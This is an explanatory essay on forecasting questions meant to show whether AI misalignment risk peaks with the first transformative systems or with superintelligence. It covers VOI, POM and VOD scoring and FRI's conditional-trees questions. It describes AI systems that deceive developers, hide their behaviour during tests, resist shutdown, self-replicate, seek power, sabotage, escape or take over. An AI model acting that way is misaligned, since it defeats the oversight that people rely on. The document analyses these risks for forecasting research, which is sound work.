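# Forecasting questions that could show when AI misalignment risk peaks

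## The dispute over when misalignment risk peaks

AI misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its designers intended. The worry is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all kinds of cognitive work. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a misaligned AGI as a superhuman system that pursues aims its designers did not intend. Several researchers see a high risk that such a system would disempower humanity, leaving people without control over their future.

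People who take misalignment risk seriously disagree about when it peaks. On the early-peak view, the risk is greatest around the first transformative AI systems, meaning AI that changes the economy or the pace of research on the scale of the industrial revolution. On the late-peak view, it is greatest once AI is far more capable than humans in every relevant domain, which many writers call superintelligence. People who expect an early peak will want most of the available effort to go into the first powerful systems, while those who expect a late peak may not be much reassured by success in aligning those systems.

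In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published two studies that tried to turn disputes about AI risk into questions with checkable answers. *Conditional trees* asked for the probability of AI-related extinction by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, asked for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by the same year. Both forecasts combine the risk from every level of capability that AI might reach this century, so they bear only indirectly on when the risk peaks.

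### The late-peak view

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known case that the danger comes from superintelligence. They divide AI development at a single point. In the passage that Adler quotes in his review of the book, AI before that point can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, while a superintelligence after it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". On this view, engineers have to align AI before that point, and it has to stay aligned afterward.

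The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, explains why ordinary testing does not close the gap. An AI that researchers can test safely sees no realistic option of taking over, so its good behaviour shows only how it acts without that option. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to vetting a colleague, Bob, for national dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, and he has no army to intimidate a parliament. Researchers could try to fake the option by convincing a weaker AI that it holds a weapon, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI dumb enough to fall for the trick differs from one that builds a real escape route and understands it in detail. Reading the AI's internal states would help only with a theory of how those states change as the AI grows more capable or designs its own successors, and the first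 true test of that theory would come when failure is fatal.

The argument shows that tests on weak systems leave something untested, but not how likely a failure is. In the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one critic observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions in a vast range of cases, with only small anomalies such as Mercury's orbit as signs that it would break down near the speed of light. A forecaster would need to know how often alignment methods survive the change from weak systems to powerful ones, and neither analogy provides that rate.

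Misalignment risk could peak at a high level of capability and still peak soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) places the irreversible threat at superintelligence and predicts that the much harder alignment problems will appear only at advanced levels. It nevertheless proposes an earlier halt, before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research, because such systems might cause rapid and uncontrollable gains in capability.

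### The early-peak view

The main reason to expect an early peak is that people must align the first very capable systems largely by themselves, while those systems, if the work succeeds, can help align later ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this argument most fully in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), where he asks what it would take to build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it looks to him much easier. It would also speed up the remaining work. If so, the hardest step for humans working without AI help is building the first trustworthy AI researcher.

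*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a direct answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, extends the mechanism into a chain. Developers first train agents on research tasks that would take a human expert about twelve months and that people can still check. They then ask those agents to build a system that reliably follows instructions on 24-month tasks, and so on for longer tasks. A weaker agent could supervise a stronger one by, for example, collecting hard forecasting problems from historical data and withholding the known answers. No system in the chain has to align something vastly smarter than itself, so the problem need not become much harder as capabilities rise.

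This reasoning is about when the risk is concentrated, and it is compatible with a low total risk. *Success without dignity*, an earlier essay, separates the "initial alignment problem" of roughly human-level AI from the later problem of stopping dangerous deployments. It treats it as plausible that the initial problem is trivial and also plausible that it is fiendishly hard. Carlsmith's mechanism establishes an early peak only if the help that aligned AI gives grows at least as fast as the difficulty of aligning its successors.

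The premise has real work to do, because greater capability by itself pushes risk up. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* separates three causes. AIs with stronger reasoning that humans cannot read are more likely to deceive their developers without detection. Companies will hand more capable AIs more autonomy and higher-stakes work. And a more capable AI has a better chance of succeeding if it attempts sabotage, escape or takeover. The essay attaches guesses to three levels of capability, on the assumption that the developer makes no particular effort against hidden misalignment:

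| What the AI can do | Risk, as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Speed up AI research and development threefold | 0.25% |
| Speed it up tenfold | 5% |
| Just manage to automate it fully | 25% |

The essay stresses that the guesses are very uncertain. They describe a hundredfold increase that ends roughly when transformative AI begins. Early-peak and late-peak forecasters can both accept all three figures and still disagree about whether risk will then fall, once aligned AIs take over the safety work, or keep rising.

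### What the two sides would have to settle

The dispute depends largely on whether an AI can be useful enough to help with safety work and still too weak to take over. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith calls this range of capability the "sweet spot". AI in this range can radically improve safety work, and human countermeasures leave it no way to disempower humanity. In the more capable "spicy zone", AI could disempower humanity, and people rely on it choosing not to. Carlsmith grants that the sweet spot may not exist, or that developers may pass through it too fast to benefit.

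Yudkowsky and Soares think no AI will be both capable enough to do the alignment work that matters and too weak to take over. An AI able to solve the alignment problem for superintelligence would, in their book's words, be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment*, likewise denies that any AI will be clever enough for that job and too dumb to rebel. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues instead that agents developers can trust with one-year research tasks would probably be enough, and that such agents need not be more capable than human geniuses. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the two views of when risk peaks differ less, since the first AI able to transform alignment research would already be able to take over.

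The two sides also disagree about what will happen before superintelligence. In the discussion under *A non-review*, a defender of gradual progress predicted a series of visible failures that would grow in size as companies deployed each new generation more widely. The defender argued that a tendency to act covertly would change gradually between models, so people would see it well before superintelligence. An opponent replied that developers could fix every failure they saw and still miss the one that appears only when takeover becomes possible, with no chance to repeat the test. Another possibility raised there was that an AI with a 10% chance of success might attempt a takeover anyway because it expects stronger rivals to replace it, which would give people a warning.

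Experience so far has moved some people towards the gradual picture. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that developers can adjust their safeguards step by step along with their models. Yudkowsky still fears there is too little time to iterate. All the steps so far fall on the safe side of his dividing line, so he gives them less weight than Leike does.

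### Three meanings of "peak"

Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about when risk peaks, because "peak" has at least three meanings. It can mean the stage with the largest share of total risk, the stage with the highest risk per year, or the stage with the highest risk given that humanity survives to reach it. In the invented figures below, each of these peaks falls in a different stage.

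| Stage | Length | Risk given survival to the stage | Chance that catastrophe falls in the stage | Share of total risk | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First transformative AI | 10 years | 20% | 20% | 43.5% | 2.0 points |
| AI beyond the best humans in most fields | 1 year | 10% | 8% | 17.4% | 8.0 points |
| AI far beyond humans in every relevant domain | 20 years | 25% | 18% | 39.1% | 0.9 points |

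The fourth column is calculated from the third. If *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ are the risks given survival to each stage, the chance that catastrophe falls in the last stage is (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)*h*₃, here 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.18. The total chance of catastrophe across the three stages is 46%. Dividing each stage's chance by that total gives its share, and dividing it by the stage's length instead gives the risk per year. In this example, far superhuman AI is the most dangerous stage to enter, but the first transformative systems account for more of the total because every future passes through them.

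Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Because this claim covers only the case where superintelligence is built, a forecaster could accept it and still assign most of the total risk to an earlier stage, for instance because she expects governments to stop development before anyone builds superintelligence.

It is also unclear whether to date the peak by when the harm occurs or by when the mistake behind it is made. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that AI research agents could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even without intending sabotage, because much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. Developers would then deploy a misaligned superintelligence by accident. This scenario could count in favour of either view,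 because the catastrophe comes late but results from an early error.

### Calendar time and capability level

The early-peak and late-peak views are claims about levels of capability. A forecast for 2100 is a claim about dates. Suppose that catastrophe requires AI to reach some dangerous level *L*. The forecast is then a product:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(*L* by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given *L* by 2100)

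If two people agree that reaching *L* this century would carry a 30% risk, but one puts the chance of reaching it by 2100 at 90% and the other at 1%, their forecasts of the overall risk are 27% and 0.3%. They disagree only about how fast AI will advance, though their forecasts make it look as if they disagree about how dangerous it is. People can also give the same forecast despite a fivefold disagreement about the danger, since a 50% chance of arrival with a 10% risk and a 10% chance of arrival with a 50% risk both give 5%.

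Drawing on an interview with the economist Ezra Karger about his work with FRI, *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) reports that even some sceptics of AI risk see a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years. A forecaster who gives a low probability of catastrophe by 2100 may therefore expect the dangerous level to arrive centuries later.

### From a dispute to a question with an answer

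A forecasting question is resolvable if people who disagree about the forecast will later agree on what happened. The question needs an event, a threshold that separates yes from no, a date, and a judge or named source. The written rules that specify these are its resolution criteria. "AI will soon become deceptive" lacks a threshold, a date, and a judge or source. Redwood Research's "threefold speed-up" has a threshold but would still need a date and someone to measure it.

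A homeowner's problem can illustrate the other terms. She wants to know whether her roof will need replacing within ten years. That is her ultimate question, written *U*: the distant outcome she cares about. A nearer question is whether a particular roofer's written report, due by 31 May, will find rot in more than two rafters. If the answer would change her forecast of *U*, the nearer question is a crux, written *C*. Her conditional forecasts are the probabilities she gives to *U* on the assumption that *C* turns out one way or the other, say 80% if the roofer finds the rot and 20% if not. If she puts the chance of rot at 25%, her present forecast of *U* has to be the weighted average:

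P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* given *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* given not *C*) = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35%

The ultimate question in both FRI studies runs to 2100, long after anyone must decide how to handle transformative AI. If the answer is yes, it will come too late to use, and there may be nobody left to record it. A no could reflect a small danger, good precautions or luck. Neither answer would show at what level of capability the danger was greatest.

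Waiting to see whether humanity survives the first transformative systems would not help much either. Suppose an early-peak forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe at that stage and a late-peak forecaster gives 2%. If an onlooker initially thinks the two are equally likely to be right and the stage passes safely, her confidence in the early-peak forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 45%, because both forecasters expected survival. A question that resolves sooner can be more informative if its answer is much more likely under one view than the other.

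## How the value of a forecasting question is measured

FRI scores a crux by its value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast of the ultimate question. The calculation needs the person's present forecast P(*U*), the chance P(*C*) that the crux resolves yes, and the forecasts they would hold after a yes and after a no. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the first three and inferred the forecast after a no. Their published numbers fit the weighted-average rule from the roof example, rearranged:

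P(*U* given not *C*) = (P(*U*) − P(*C*) × P(*U* given *C*)) / P(not *C*)

### From a change of forecast to a score

VOI is the expected gain in log score, a common measure of forecast accuracy. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The best score is 0, which requires a probability of 100%. FRI's published values are consistent with base-10 logarithms. In that base, a probability of 80% scores −0.097 and a probability of 20% scores −0.699.

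Suppose the answer to a crux moves someone from an old forecast *p* to a new forecast *r*. If the new forecast is right, switching to it improves their expected log score by

KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = *r* × log(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) × log((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the forecast does not move, and it grows as the new forecast gets further from the old one. Nobody knows the answer to the crux in advance, so VOI averages the divergence over both answers, using the person's own view of how likely each is:

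VOI = P(*C*) × KL(P(*U* given *C*) ‖ P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × KL(P(*U* given not *C*) ‖ P(*U*))

Appendix 2 of the FRI report describes this measure, which reproduces the report's worked example. An invented forecaster, Alice, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show behaviour aimed at replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. Her forecast of catastrophe would rise to 28% if it did and fall to 15.7% if it did not. The divergence after a yes answer is 0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80), or about 0.0080.

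| Answer | Chance | Alice's new forecast | Divergence | Chance × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 28% | 0.0080 | 0.0028 |
| No | 65% | 15.7% | 0.0027 | 0.0017 |

The last column adds up to a VOI of 0.0045, which means little on its own. FRI therefore compares it with the score of a perfect crux, one whose answer would settle the ultimate question. Alice thinks such a crux has a 20% chance of sending her forecast to 100% and an 80% chance of sending it to zero, so its VOI is

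0.2 × log(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log(1/0.8) = 0.217

The question's percent of maximum (POM) is 0.0045 divided by 0.217, or 2.08%. Using natural logarithms would multiply both numbers by about 2.3, so the POM would be the same. A POM of 2% is good for this study, close to the scores of the cruxes that ranked highest among participants worried about AI.

The maximum is also the entropy of Alice's forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty, so *Conditional trees* interprets POM as the share of a person's uncertainty that the crux is expected to remove. This is true only of the average over both answers. A yes would make Alice less certain by moving her forecast from 20% to 28%, closer to even odds, and her entropy would rise from 0.217 to about 0.258. A no would lower it to about 0.189. A footnote in *Conditional trees* mistakenly equates the divergence after a yes with the fall in entropy after a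 yes. In this example, the divergence is positive but the entropy rises.

These scores depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which may be wrong. *CruxBench* (2026), which scores cruxes written by AI models, instead uses forecasts recorded on a forecasting platform before and after each crux resolved.

A crux can also have a VOI of zero for the ultimate question and still be very informative about when risk peaks. A forecaster might give a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by the first transformative systems and another 10% to one caused by far more capable AI. A crux with a 50% chance of resolving yes could change these to 18% and 2% if it does, or to 2% and 18% if it doesn't. The total stays at 20% either way, so the VOI is zero. If the ultimate question were instead whether any catastrophe that happens will come from the first transformative systems, the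 forecast would move from 50% to either 90% or 10%, and the same crux would have a POM of 53%. Both FRI studies used the total risk by 2100 as their ultimate question, so their rankings could miss a crux of this kind.

### Unlikely events and small probabilities

A question can have a low VOI even when a yes would greatly change a forecast, if a yes is very unlikely. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would raise Alice's forecast from 20% to 99%. The divergence after a yes is 0.669, more than eighty times the figure for the self-replication crux, but multiplied by one in a thousand it adds only 0.0007 to the VOI. A no is almost certain and would barely change her forecast. The question's POM is 0.3%, about a seventh of the self-replication crux's.

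This makes VOI a good guide to which questions are worth waiting for, but a poor one for choosing which warning signs to monitor. Rosenberg and colleagues note that people often use "crux" for any event that would change their view a lot, however unlikely the event is. They list such events separately as "red flags" if the events would raise the forecast.

The score also depends on whose estimate of P(*C*) is used. If a skeptic thinks a crux is very unlikely to resolve yes and a concerned colleague thinks it is more likely, the colleague expects the skeptic to learn more from it than the skeptic expects to. FRI calculated this version of the score by combining one group's changes of forecast with the other group's probabilities for the crux. One crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar body will find by the end of 2030 that AI can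 replicate, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The skeptics' median VOI for this question was 0.00000076 using their own probabilities and 0.000091, about 120 times higher, using the concerned group's.

FRI chose a logarithmic scale because many of its forecasters were changing their forecasts from one very small probability to another. Rosenberg and colleagues think that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. This is reasonable because the first change requires evidence about twice as likely in worlds where a catastrophe happens as in worlds where it doesn't, while the second requires evidence only about 1.24 times as likely.

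The move from 0.1% ranks above the move from 15% only after each divergence is divided by the maximum for its starting forecast, which gives 4.9% and 0.8% respectively. Before that division, the move from 15% to 18% is thirty times larger in percentage points and about nine times larger in divergence, at 0.00146 against 0.00017. POM therefore matters more than the use of logarithms when comparing people who start far apart.

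### Why a skeptic's expected change is small

Because a person's present forecast must be the weighted average of the forecasts they might hold later, it limits how much they can expect to change their mind. Suppose someone now at 0.1% gives probability *q* to later holding 1% or more. Those cases alone contribute at least *q* × 1% to the average, and the rest cannot contribute less than zero. So

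*q* × 1% ≤ 0.1%, which means *q* ≤ 10%

Even 10% is possible only if the forecast falls to exactly zero in every other case. *Conditional trees* gives a more extreme example, in which an invented forecaster, Adeeb, puts the ultimate question at one in a million. He can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that his forecast will ever reach 0.1%, and at most a one-in-a-million chance that he will ever become certain of catastrophe.

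Someone who expects to be more worried later, on average, should already be more worried now. On a call, one skeptic in the adversarial collaboration suggested there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. The skeptic then realised that "maybe that means my forecast is too low", and raised it tenfold.

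The limit also reduces the VOI available to skeptics. At the start of the project, the median skeptic gave catastrophe a 0.1% chance, and the median member of the concerned group gave it 25%. A perfect crux would have a VOI of about 0.0034 for the skeptic and 0.24 for the concerned member, roughly seventy times as much. A skeptic's small expected update is therefore partly due to a low starting probability and is not by itself evidence of stubbornness, though this does not mean that 0.1% was a sensible place to start.

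POM allows a fairer comparison. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned forecaster at 25% and a skeptic at 1%, each with a crux that has a 20% chance of resolving yes. The concerned forecaster would move to 6.2% after a yes and 29.7% after a no, and the skeptic would move to 3.37% after a yes and 0.41% after a no. By the formula above, the concerned forecaster's VOI is more than five times the skeptic's, 0.0127 against 0.0023. But the skeptic's crux has a higher POM, which measures VOI as a share of the most each forecaster could learn, at about 9.5% against about 5%.

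### Measuring disagreement between two people

A crux can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer together. To measure its effect on their disagreement, FRI uses the value of discrimination (VOD). It starts from the divergence between their forecasts, *a* and *b*, taken in both directions because nobody knows which of them is right:

*D* = KL(*a* ‖ *b*) + KL(*b* ‖ *a*)

This simplifies to the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of their odds. VOD is the present *D* minus the *D* expected after the crux resolves:

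VOD = *D* now − [P(*C*) × *D* after a yes + P(not *C*) × *D* after a no]

A positive VOD marks a convergent crux, which is expected to bring the two people closer together, and a negative VOD marks a divergent crux, which is expected to drive them further apart. Dividing VOD by the present *D* gives VOD's own percent of maximum, where 100% means the crux is expected to end the disagreement.

The two people may also disagree about P(*C*), so FRI pools their estimates. It multiplies their odds, takes the square root and turns the result back into a probability.

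FRI gives an invented example in which this works almost perfectly. One forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% and the other at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused transformative economic growth by 2030, and below 1% if it did not. Almost all of their disagreement comes from how likely they think that growth is, which the first forecaster puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Learning whether it happened would therefore remove 99.3% of their disagreement.

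The pairs in the actual study disagreed much more. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every skeptic with every member of the concerned group, making 121 pairs, and ranked the pairs by the percentage of disagreement removed. They worked through the METR question for the median pair, a skeptic given the alias Blake and a member of the concerned group given the alias Yael. The last column below applies the formula for *D* to Blake's and Yael's published forecasts.

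| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in points | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake put the chance of a yes at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds, 0.176 and 0.460, is 0.285, which converts to a pooled chance of 0.285/1.285, or 22.17%. The expected *D* is then 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401, or 0.466. The crux is expected to remove about 5.3% of the disagreement, which matches FRI's 5.35% apart from rounding.

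FRI also reports the result in percentage points, as a fall in the expected gap from 22.7 to 21.48. That figure matches a 5.35% cut applied to the original 22.7 points, so it translates the change in the logarithmic measure into points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives a different answer:

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

On this calculation the gap narrows by about one point, slightly less than the 1.22 points FRI reports, and most of the disagreement remains either way.

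Blake's view hardly changes whatever the answer, so nearly all the convergence depends on Yael becoming less worried after a no. A yes would widen the gap. Yael does not expect convergence, because with Yael's own 31.5% chance of a yes, the expected gap is still 22.7 points and the expected *D* is almost unchanged. The weighted-average rule requires this when the other person's view barely changes. With Blake's 15% chance, the expected *D* would fall by nearly 10%. The published 5% comes from averaging their two estimates of that chance, so it is what an onlooker who gave both equal weight should expect.

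The same mechanism can produce a divergent crux. If a worried person thinks good news is fairly likely and an unmoved skeptic thinks it is very unlikely, the pooled estimate gives more weight than the worried person did to the case where the good news never comes. The worried person then becomes more worried, and the gap between them grows.

### What "conditional on" means

FRI asked participants for their probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". Participants could read this as asking what the event would cause if everything else stayed the same, or what someone should believe about the world after learning that it had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues recognised the ambiguity and concluded from participants' written reasons that most had read it the second way. *Conditional trees* did not limit its links to causal ones, and its interviewers did not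 ask which were causal.

The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Rosenberg and colleagues use the example of AI regulation, which might reduce risk but might also pass only because AI had become alarming. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI is equally likely to turn out alarming or calm. Regulation would cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 30% if AI is alarming, and from 4% to 2% if it is calm. The chance that governments pass it is 90% if AI is alarming and 10% if it is calm.

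| | Risk with regulation | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reading: someone imposes or blocks it, whatever AI is like | 16% | 22% |
| Evidential reading: people learn whether it passed | 27.2% | 7.6% |

Regulation lowers the risk in both cases, but learning that it has passed should make people more worried. The first row is useful to a government deciding whether to regulate, and the second is useful to someone looking for warning signs.

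VOI also needs the second row, because the weighted-average rule applies when people learn whether regulation passed, not when they imagine imposing it. In this example, the overall risk is 17.4% and regulation has a 50% chance of passing. If a participant read the question causally and answered 16%, the rule would give a forecast of 18.8% if regulation did not pass, which matches neither row of the table. The question would then appear to have almost no value, even though it is highly informative.

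A conditional forecast can leave out a lot about timing, as answers to a question about transformative growth show. Xander, a member of the concerned group who put the risk at about 35%, would lower it to perhaps 25% on learning that the world economy had grown by more than 15% in a year. Xander reasoned that by then AGI, and almost certainly superintelligence, would exist and would not have killed humanity during that year. The lower forecast reflects humanity's survival of that danger, but it does not show whether AGI or superintelligence seemed more dangerous to Xander, who assumed both had already arrived.

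Two people who both treat the condition as evidence may still picture different events. Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen with suggesting that, if told an AI had resisted shutdown, a worried forecaster might imagine it defying powerful governments, while a skeptic might imagine a harmless case that only technically meets the resolution criteria. James, a skeptic, made a similar point about the METR question, noting that AI might have all three abilities in a very weak form. Some of the disagreement that remains when forecasters suppose a crux has resolved yes may therefore come from imagining different events, and the actual event could settle that part.

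## Questions drawn from expert interviews: the conditional trees study

Someone has to write questions before a score can rank them, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed writing them in clusters. Tetlock is known for his work on superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions). In Bayesian question clustering, a forecaster breaks a large question that nobody can yet answer into many small yes-or-no questions, whose answers together point towards an answer to the large one. In 2016, Muehlhauser passed on Tetlock's request for such questions about advanced AI in *Tetlock wants suggestions for strong AI signposts*.

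When someone asked in *Edge Master Class 2015* whether superforecasters write good questions, Tetlock (2015) replied that nobody knew how closely skill at forecasting and skill at writing questions go together. He also called the columnist Tom Friedman an insightful source of questions, though he knew of no evidence that Friedman forecast well.

*Conditional trees*, which Tetlock co-wrote, splits the work in a way that fits this view. AI experts proposed most of the events, FRI staff turned them into questions, and superforecasters did most of the rating. The main project ran from May 2022 to October 2023.

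### From an interview to a question

FRI interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. FRI defined this as the world's population falling below 5,000 at any time before then, with AI as a direct or proximate cause. The adversarial collaboration used a definition of existential catastrophe instead, so forecasts from the two studies are not directly comparable.

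FRI's definition also covers misuse, so misalignment is only part of the risk that the study measured. For example, a pandemic that people engineered with AI's help would count even if the AI did exactly what its users wanted, as long as the pandemic could hardly have happened without AI's substantial involvement in the preceding year.

The interviewee then named events that would substantially change this forecast and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Interviewers usually asked for a path of increasingly strong warning signs at three successive dates, with a new forecast of extinction after each. These answers formed a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event splits the future into a yes branch and a no branch. The 10% minimum could apply to an event's chance given that the earlier events on the path had happened, so a path of three events could meet it with an overall chance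 of one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

FRI first used fixed dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070. These dates did not suit interviewees who expected rapid progress in AI, so interviewers started letting people choose their own.

FRI had hoped to interview people whose views covered every combination of high or low risk and fast or slow AI progress. But it found its experts through its funders and contacts, and most of them were worried. Of the 21, 13 put the chance of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%. The median expert in an earlier FRI tournament had said 3%. FRI added the three superforecasters, whose estimates were all below 10%, to include some less worried views.

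Eight question writers turned the interview notes into 75 questions. They tried to keep each interviewee's meaning, but adjusted thresholds and dropped conditions that would have made one answer nearly certain. One expert's warning sign was that an extinction-level virus is physically possible and within reach of small groups. For the resulting question to resolve yes, at least 60% of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists must agree by 2030 that people can, or probably will within 70 years, create a pathogen that could threaten extinction. At least 30% must also agree that it could probably be made for less than $5 million. A panel can settle this by then, but the answer depends on expert opinion about the next 70 years, and the question could resolve yes even if nobody has made such a virus.

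Rating all 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. Five people who knew the concerned experts' views well stood in for the experts in this first round. Eleven of the new questions reached the main survey, including two that FRI drew at random from those both groups had ranked in the bottom half. FRI later added two more. In the main survey, it asked the same eight superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question. It also recruited eleven experts from a list for the adversarial collaboration. Each expert rated three or six questions, so only four to six experts rated each question.

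Even with more time, many forecasters struggled to give answers that were consistent with each other. Some gave the yes branch more risk than their total forecast allowed and were asked to revise their answers.

### A tree in words

FRI built a true conditional tree only for the superforecasters, because it did not ask the experts about combinations of events. Seven superforecasters gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of answers to four questions. The simplified version of their tree has two questions, one on extinction-level pathogens by 2030 and one on mass deaths caused by AI by 2050.

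The tree starts with a 0.94% chance of extinction by 2100. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both questions would resolve yes, which would raise the forecast to 6.21%. If both resolve no, the forecast falls by about half. The full tree adds a question on AI locking people out of basic services by 2030 and another on power-seeking AI by 2050. Four yes answers multiply the starting forecast by 10.7, to about 10%, and four no answers multiply it by 0.3, to about 0.3%.

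The branch with two yes answers contributes 2.82% × 6.21%, or about 0.18 percentage points, to the total risk of 0.94%. By these forecasts, about four-fifths of the risk lies in futures where at least one of the two warning signs never appears, so someone who waited for both before taking the danger seriously would miss most of it.

The starting forecast is also nearly four times the 0.25% that the superforecasters gave on average in the main survey of July 2023. By the tree survey in early 2024, one superforecaster had moved from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. Those two changes would bring a simple average to about 0.8% at most. The rest of the gap seems to come from how FRI combined the answers. It averaged the chance of each scenario and the risk within each scenario separately, then multiplied the averages.

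### The questions with the highest scores

The table gives each group's average chance of a yes and average percent of maximum (POM).

| Question | Date | Superforecasters: chance of yes | Superforecasters: POM | Experts: chance of yes | Experts: POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes mass deaths and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6% | 6.34% | not asked | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
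| Deep learning revenue keeps doubling | 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 17% | 0.64% |
| Power-seeking AI shut down | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 54% | 3.00% |
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible | 2030 | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
| Deceptive AI | 2030 | 32% | 0.98% | 66% | 0.85% |
| High AI investment, poor safety indicators | 2070 | 38% | 0.54% | 19% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI | 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 46% | 14.71% |
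| Human–machine intelligence parity (from a platform) | 2040 | 53% | 0.14% | 60% | 4.19% |
| AI buys goods autonomously | 2030 | 35% | 0.02% | 54% | 0.98% |

The superforecasters' top question resolves yes only if AI systems kill more than a million people by 2050, in one incident or a series of related incidents within a year. A panel must find that no human in nominal control of the systems intended the deaths. Within two years, a panel must also find that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident over the next three years by less than 10%. The condition about intent makes this one of the few questions in the survey that largely separates accidents and misalignment from deliberate killing.

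The administrative disempowerment question resolves yes if any one of five things happens in some country by 2030. For instance, AI systems might keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election, or restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. The other three conditions cover frozen assets, internet access, and legal limits on housing or jobs. None of the five requires the AI to act against its operators' wishes. A government that used AI to enforce a travel ban could therefore trigger a yes, which would be stronger evidence of political repression than of misalignment.

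One person accounts for most of this question's 3.55% score among superforecasters. This forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Since 0.5% × 10% is 0.05%, that unlikely branch held half of the extinction risk they saw. Under the VOI formula, these answers give a POM of about 25%. The other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5%, and on average, a yes would not have changed their extinction forecasts. The question on mass deaths also ranks first because of one strong opinion. FRI kept such answers in the averages because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population.

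The experts' average answer implied that administrative disempowerment would raise the risk by a factor of 1.9, from about 17% to 32%. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary of the study, Will Aldred asked why such a warning should raise the forecast so much, since it might also frighten leaders and the public into acting. FRI replied that few experts had rated the question, and that they might not expect this harm to provoke a useful response. It added that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration had become less worried after a different kind of warning, with escalating deaths or damage.

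The wording may explain part of this. The expert who proposed the event had included an inadequate response, such as security theatre, as part of the warning sign, but the question writers left that condition out. Raters therefore had to imagine what happened next, and a rater who imagined a weak response would become more worried than one who imagined a strong one.

The power-seeking question includes developers' response in its resolution criteria. It resolves yes if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, because it has done something like gather significant resources, manipulate people, hack or copy itself. When FRI reran the ranking on resampled answers, this was the superforecasters' most robust question for 2050 to 2070, ranking above other questions 87% of the time. Its ranking depended less on a single rater than that of the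 question on mass deaths, which did so 67% of the time.

### Comparison with popular forecasting questions

FRI compared its questions with ten popular AI questions, chosen mainly by number of participants, from the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. *long list of ai questions*, a separate catalogue written for the funder Open Philanthropy, notes that Metaculus wants explicit, rigorous questions while Manifold is much more permissive, so the ten questions come from sites with different standards.

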